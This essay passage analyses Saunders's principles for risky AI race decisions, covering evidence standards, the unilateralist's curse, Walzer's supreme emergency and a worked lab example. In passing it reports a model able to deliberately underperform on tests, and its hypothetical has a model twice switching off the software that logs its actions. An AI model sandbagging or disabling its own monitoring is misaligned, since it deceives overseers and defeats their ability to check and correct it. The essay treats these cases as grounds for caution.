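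### Rules for high-risk decisions

The first two principles apply to any high-risk decision, even if there is no rival. Saunders's example for the first is the Manhattan Project, which was kept secret from most of Congress. He accepts that some secrecy may be necessary, but thinks "information leaking to enemies" should not excuse it in every case. The people in charge should be able to name a specific threat based on current intelligence. They can also ask outsiders about hypothetical situations in advance, without revealing what they are building. At a minimum, some decision-makers should have no conflict of interest. Saunders would not rely on the people who built a system and worked hard to make it safe, because they find it difficult to think critically about how it could still go wrong.

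A commenter doubted that sharing authority more widely would help, since large groups are often confused and public pressure leads organisations to protect their image instead of telling the truth. Saunders appears to have conceded that he had been too idealistic and had defined the principle poorly, though he still wanted companies to try to share authority more widely. Another commenter would have emphasised transparency instead of authority. That advice is easier to adopt but weaker, because a company can follow it without letting anyone else decide.

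Saunders accused Anthropic of acting against the first principle over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove a proposed Frontier Model Division, arguing that its mandate was too vague. The division would have advised the state's attorney general but could not have imposed fines. Anthropic also argued that sceptics of catastrophic risk should be free to ignore it "at their own peril". Saunders answered that other people would share the peril. He expects the first AI catastrophe to come from someone who miscalculated the risk or didn't believe in it, and legal liability would do little to deter such a person.

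The second principle requires a written case that counts the harm to the rest of society, examines the costs as rigorously as the benefits, leaves a wide margin for error and goes to independent reviewers. Saunders ranks the evidence it might contain, from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the danger is impossible. He thinks this is out of reach for AI, because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically.
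2. A solid theory that allows a precise estimate of the risk, as in nuclear physics.
3. A "safety case", meaning an argument that dangerous behaviour can't happen, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to demonstrate dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Proof that the system can be dangerous, together with a deep enough understanding to prevent all similar problems.
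6. Proof that the system can be dangerous, and a patch that stops only the behaviour already seen.
7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers have found serious holes.
8. An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has seen.
9. "Vibes", or a general impression that the system is probably fine.

He considers a patch unacceptable when the risk is catastrophic, because developers who don't understand a fault can't know how many others like it remain. The order of the fourth and fifth items is debatable, because tests that find nothing are less reassuring if a model can deliberately underperform, as OpenAI found Astra could. A fault that developers have found, explained and removed might be better evidence than a search that found nothing.

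### Does "overwhelming evidence" amount to a ban?

Saunders suggested that benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a risky step, but benefits 10 times as large might. A commenter thought this standard would cripple many responsible developers. AI labs did not protect their technical secrets well, so by continuing to work they made it easier for someone dangerous to steal those secrets. The commenter doubted that even a fairly responsible lab could show ten times as much benefit as harm without spending a crippling amount on security.

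The commenter's other example was the American project with an 8% chance of AI takeover and the careless Chinese one with a 50% chance. If the American project stopped and the Chinese one won, the risk of takeover would be about six times as high. That is less than ten times, so the ten-to-one rule would still forbid the Americans to proceed.

The ten-to-one rule is even stricter for a single step in a race. In the first example of Alice and Bob, the step raised Alice's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and added 1 point of risk. For the benefit to be ten times the added risk, catastrophe would have to be 200 points more likely if Bob won than if Alice did, which is impossible. Even if catastrophe were certain under Bob and impossible under Alice, she would have to gain 10 points in her chance of winning for every point of risk. If the difference were 42 points, as in the commenter's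 example, she would have to gain about 24. Few steps could pass, so the rule comes close to a ban on racing.

Saunders appears to have dropped it in the discussion, at least for percentage points of extinction risk. He said he wanted something more like a "95% chance of being net-positive", after allowing for bias. The sensible reading is that the actor should be 95% confident that the step is worth its risks. He can't have meant that a step is acceptable if it turns out well 95% of the time, because that would allow a 1 in 20 chance of extinction, and he thinks even 1 in 1,000 is likely too high.

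This is a much looser rule. Suppose Alice breaks even if the difference between winners is 20 points, and her estimate of that difference has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, she can be 95% confident that the true difference is at least 20 once her estimate reaches about 36, or 1.8 times the break-even figure. With a typical error of 20 points, she would need an estimate of about 53. She can therefore pass more easily by claiming a smaller error, which is easy for a confident company, so it matters a great deal who estimates the error.

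Another commenter preferred to ask how many people without a conflict of interest had studied the decision, how varied they were and how much they agreed. This seems a better safeguard than either number, because it doesn't amount to a ban and a company can't satisfy it by adjusting its own estimates.

### Rules for racing

Saunders gives two conditions for leaving a race: either the actor is far enough ahead that it doesn't need to go faster, or one of the competitors has changed so that it matters less who wins. He thinks an AI company could leave without shutting down, by no longer making its models more capable and working on products and reliability instead. It would still have something to sell, so leaving would cost less than it sounds. Outsiders could also check whether it was still training more capable models.

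The fourth principle is to avoid "racing your own shadow", which means racing because one assumes that a rival is close. For a race with China, Saunders wants evidence from people who track data centre construction there, and would not accept rough estimates of how quickly the country could build. A company could also record its forecasts of competitors' next models and publish them later, which would show whether it habitually overestimated its competitors.

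Better intelligence about rivals may make a race more dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams usually took more risks when they knew one another's capabilities. A lab that discovers it is slightly behind may cut its safety work to catch up. The fourth principle is therefore safer when combined with the second, which limits what a lab may do when it learns it is behind.

On the fifth principle, Saunders admits that he fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but he is more afraid that both sides will escalate, come to depend on AI and cut corners on safety. The principle requires an actor to compare those two fears. For rival companies, outside reviewers could compare safety practices without seeing the companies' names, which would make it harder for a lab to favour itself.

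Under the sixth principle, racers should try negotiating even if they expect to fail, because nobody reaches an agreement without trying. Saunders also suggests competing on safety and reliability, and making it easier for foreign AI researchers to move to the United States. He wonders whether America could have prevented a German bomb just by recruiting the scientists who could build one. That is doubtful, since Heisenberg and other able physicists stayed in Germany.

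Saunders's most dangerous alternative to racing is sabotage. The Allies attacked the production of heavy water in occupied Norway, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He wouldn't condone such attacks on AI projects today, or attacks by anyone except a government, but he thinks they might be better than a race if some party were behaving recklessly. However, a government that has just suffered an attack is unlikely to agree to inspections.

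Racers may object that they could lose their lead during talks while a rival pretends to negotiate. But Alice can keep working while she talks, and she can set a deadline. In that case, Saunders is right that talks require little sacrifice compared with racing. Alice loses time only if she agrees to stop before Bob does. If that is the only credible offer, the principle doesn't specify how much time she should be willing to lose.

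### Rules about power and one's own integrity

The seventh principle is about what happens to a technology after its inventors hand it over. Szilárd and Einstein had some influence over whether the United States began an atomic project, but almost none over how it used the bomb. An AI researcher probably has the most influence before a system exists, and so should ask who will control it before building it.

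The eighth principle lists warning signs for people inside an organisation: others keep important information from them or shut them out of decisions, nobody corrects bad decisions, or their leaders answer to nobody and don't seriously consider alternatives. Saunders thinks the safest response is usually to leave, as he did.

If the most careful people leave first, the company may become more reckless. A later comment, apparently also by Saunders, is milder. He would not blame someone who thought carefully and concluded that they had no real power to change anything, but he thought it somewhat blameworthy never to consider the question. He suggested that employees might decide in advance what chance of success a campaign for a pause would need before they would resign and support it. Unlike a company's exit condition, this personal one would not need a board's approval.

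### The unilateralist's curse

One case for caution doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever has the most favourable opinion of the act, and that opinion is often too favourable.

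If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that at least one takes it is:

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

Suppose five labs each have an independent 20% chance of making this mistake. The chance that all five avoid it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one takes the step is about 67%. With ten labs it would be 89%. To bring the figure for five labs down to 20%, each would have to cut its error rate to about 4%.

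Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone until the group no longer acts too often. One way to do this is to hold a majority vote. If the five labs in the example voted, at least three would have to be wrong for the group to act wrongly, and the chance of that is only about 6%.

Actors who can't communicate can instead require a higher estimated value before they act. In a version of the model where each actor's estimate of a step's value is typically off by 1 unit, a lone actor should take the step if its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1. These results support Saunders's demand for a margin and suggest that it should be wider when more labs could take the same step.

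*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that people often talk as if the unilateralist's curse affected every kind of actor, when rational actors would correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors could do this without even communicating. But the required reasoning is difficult, which is a good argument for a simple rule.

AI labs don't fit the model exactly. They hire from one another and use similar tests, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance that anyone took the harmful step would fall to 20%. But then all five would take it, and a vote wouldn't help.

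The model also assumes that a step is worth the same whoever takes it, but a racer thinks its own step is good and its rival's is bad. A vote could still work. In the earlier example of four labs, if any lab proposed a step, the other three would vote against it. No lab would then take a step, which is the outcome all four preferred.

Scientists have made a joint decision of this kind before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They did not have to persuade trillion-dollar companies or a hostile government to join them.

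A vote among frontier developers would also be skewed, because people who judged the technology too dangerous may never have built the capacity to develop it. Bostrom and colleagues note this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect. They also discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Strict conformity would have kept him quiet, so a rule for AI companies should restrain people who want to take a dangerous step without silencing those who want to warn the public.

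### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, developed a strict test for extreme measures in war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) argues that armies must not deliberately attack civilians except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Even then, leaders may not attack innocent people while they have other means of fighting and winning.

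Walzer thinks Britain may have met this test when it began bombing German cities in late 1940. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, a Nazi victory would have been immeasurably awful, and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. But in July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that the Soviet and American war efforts had opened other possibilities. Britain still continued the raids until 1945, and they killed far more civilians after the emergency had passed than during it. Supporters of the bombing now usually argued that it would end the war sooner and save lives, rather than that it was needed to avoid defeat.

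Most racing arguments would fail Walzer's test. A rival's victory might be horrifying, but it is seldom imminent, and racers often haven't tried the alternatives. Walzer also warns against declaring an emergency too early. In the first months of the Second World War, when British leaders still hoped for a quick victory, Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" to justify mining neutral Norway's waters.

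A developer can answer that if it waits until a rival's superintelligence is imminent, it will be years too late to catch up. The scientists of 1939 could have said the same about a German bomb. But a developer can prepare in many ways that don't put the world in grave danger, such as securing its secrets, hiring researchers and studying how to control AI. It needs an emergency exception only for the dangerous step.

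Walzer was writing about deliberate killing, while an AI developer would only be taking a risk. But Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that supreme emergencies should not be limited to intended deaths, because people already face one if they have moral reasons to do something they foresee will kill the innocent. A 1% risk of human extinction is not certain to kill anyone, but it amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so the developer's good intentions hardly seem a reason for a lower standard.

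Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, rejects Walzer's exception altogether. He argues that it contradicts Walzer's belief in individual rights and weakens the most important restraint on war. He adds that Britain was not really alone in 1940, since Australia, Canada, India and other countries were helping it. He also thinks there are always better alternatives, because attacking an enemy's forces makes more military sense than attacking its civilians. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends the exception as "tightly cabined", or narrowly confined.

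*Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether an enemy could use the same exception. This is a serious problem for racers, because if Alice may endanger the world when she thinks Bob's victory would be intolerable, Bob may do so when he thinks the same of hers. A rule consequentialist has to judge the exception by what happens when both use it. It is tolerable only if a third party could verify its conditions, so it could depend on how close Bob is to finishing but not on how much Alice fears him.

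Hooker's own set of rules also has an exception, an overriding rule to prevent disasters. A racer could invoke it to justify a risky step that would stop Bob from winning. But that step also risks a disaster, so the rule can't justify it without evidence about which danger is greater.

### If only the careful follow the rules

If rules bind only scrupulous developers, careless ones might win the race. Hooker discusses a general form of this objection, in which the philosopher Douglas Portmore argued that people have no sufficient reason to follow a burdensome rule when others ignore it and following it would do no good. Parfit replied that the best rules must work when different numbers of people accept them, and that one of these rules would tell people not to make useless sacrifices.

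Racers make a stronger objection, that a careful developer might do harm by holding back and letting a worse one win. But most of Saunders's principles don't require holding back. Alice can write down her exit conditions, track her rivals, make Bob an offer and show her reasoning to outsiders without losing much time. If the evidence shows that Bob is close and far more dangerous, the principles may allow her to race.

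The objection is serious when Alice is right about Bob but can't prove it, because a demanding standard of evidence will sometimes stop the better competitor. But it will also stop competitors who wrongly think they are better, and there are probably more of those, as in the example of the four labs. A racer who asks for an exemption because it is unusually responsible is asking others to trust the judgement that the rules are meant to check.

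Another objection to exit conditions is that the people they bind usually interpret them. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to keep it, and Churchill kept bombing after describing the change that removed his original reason for it. A vague condition such as "a significant lead" is easier to explain away than "a lead of four months, as judged by outside evaluators".

A company could also agree that any change to its conditions will take effect only after, say, six months, and will never apply to a decision it is already considering. It could then correct a badly chosen threshold, but not as soon as the threshold became inconvenient. The board could still abandon the whole arrangement unless a law or contract prevented it. But if the conditions were clear, employees and the public could tell when the company had broken its word, and employees who had set their own exit conditions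 would know when to act.

### One decision from start to finish

Suppose Alice runs an AI lab and wants a new model to take over most of its research. Her executives think this will raise the lab's chance of beating Bob's from 50% to 60% but add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. They also believe catastrophe is 30 points more likely if Bob wins. The expected benefit is 10% of 30, or 3 points, which exceeds the 1 point of added risk. On this calculation alone, going ahead is the better choice.

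Under the first principle, Alice brings in a government evaluator and a panel of outsiders who own no shares in the lab. They check how close the race is, as the fourth principle requires. Bob's newest model scores almost as well as hers, but he trained it partly on her models' answers. The panel concludes that he is five months behind and that the step would raise her chance of winning by only 4 points. For the step to break even, catastrophe would have to be 25 points more likely if Bob won than if Alice did. After comparing the two labs' safety records for the fifth principle, the panel puts the difference at 15 points. The benefit is now 0.6 points, less than the 1 point of added risk.

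The second principle gives another reason to stop. In tests, the model twice switched off the software that records its actions. Engineers have blocked the commands it used, but they don't know why it used them. Saunders considers this kind of patch unacceptable as evidence, and it suggests that the estimate of 1 point was little more than a guess.

Alice's exit condition, written under the third principle, was that she would stop making more capable models and move those researchers to reliability if outsiders found that she was more than four months ahead. She now does both, and under the sixth principle she offers Bob a joint limit on automated research, with inspections and a six-week deadline. Under the seventh, she has already agreed to explain herself in writing to her board and the regulator if she overrules the panel. If she overrules it anyway and orders her staff to keep the report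 secret, her head of safety will see the warning signs described in the eighth principle and must decide whether to resign.

The case is harder if Bob is level with her and barely tests his models. Suppose the step would again raise her chance of winning by 10 points, and the panel thinks catastrophe is 60 points more likely if Bob wins. The step then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 points through her better chance of winning, and adds 1 point of its own. It fails the ten-to-one rule but passes the 95% rule, even if the panel's estimate of the difference has a typical error of 20 points. Alice should still find out why the model switched off its records, and ask the government to restrain Bob in the meantime.

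If Bob is weeks from finishing and the government refuses to act, Walzer's exception might permit the step, while Saunders's rule on evidence would still forbid it. But the panel's figure of 60 points depends on Alice being able to control what she builds. If she can't explain her own model's behaviour, she has little reason to think her victory would be that much safer than Bob's.
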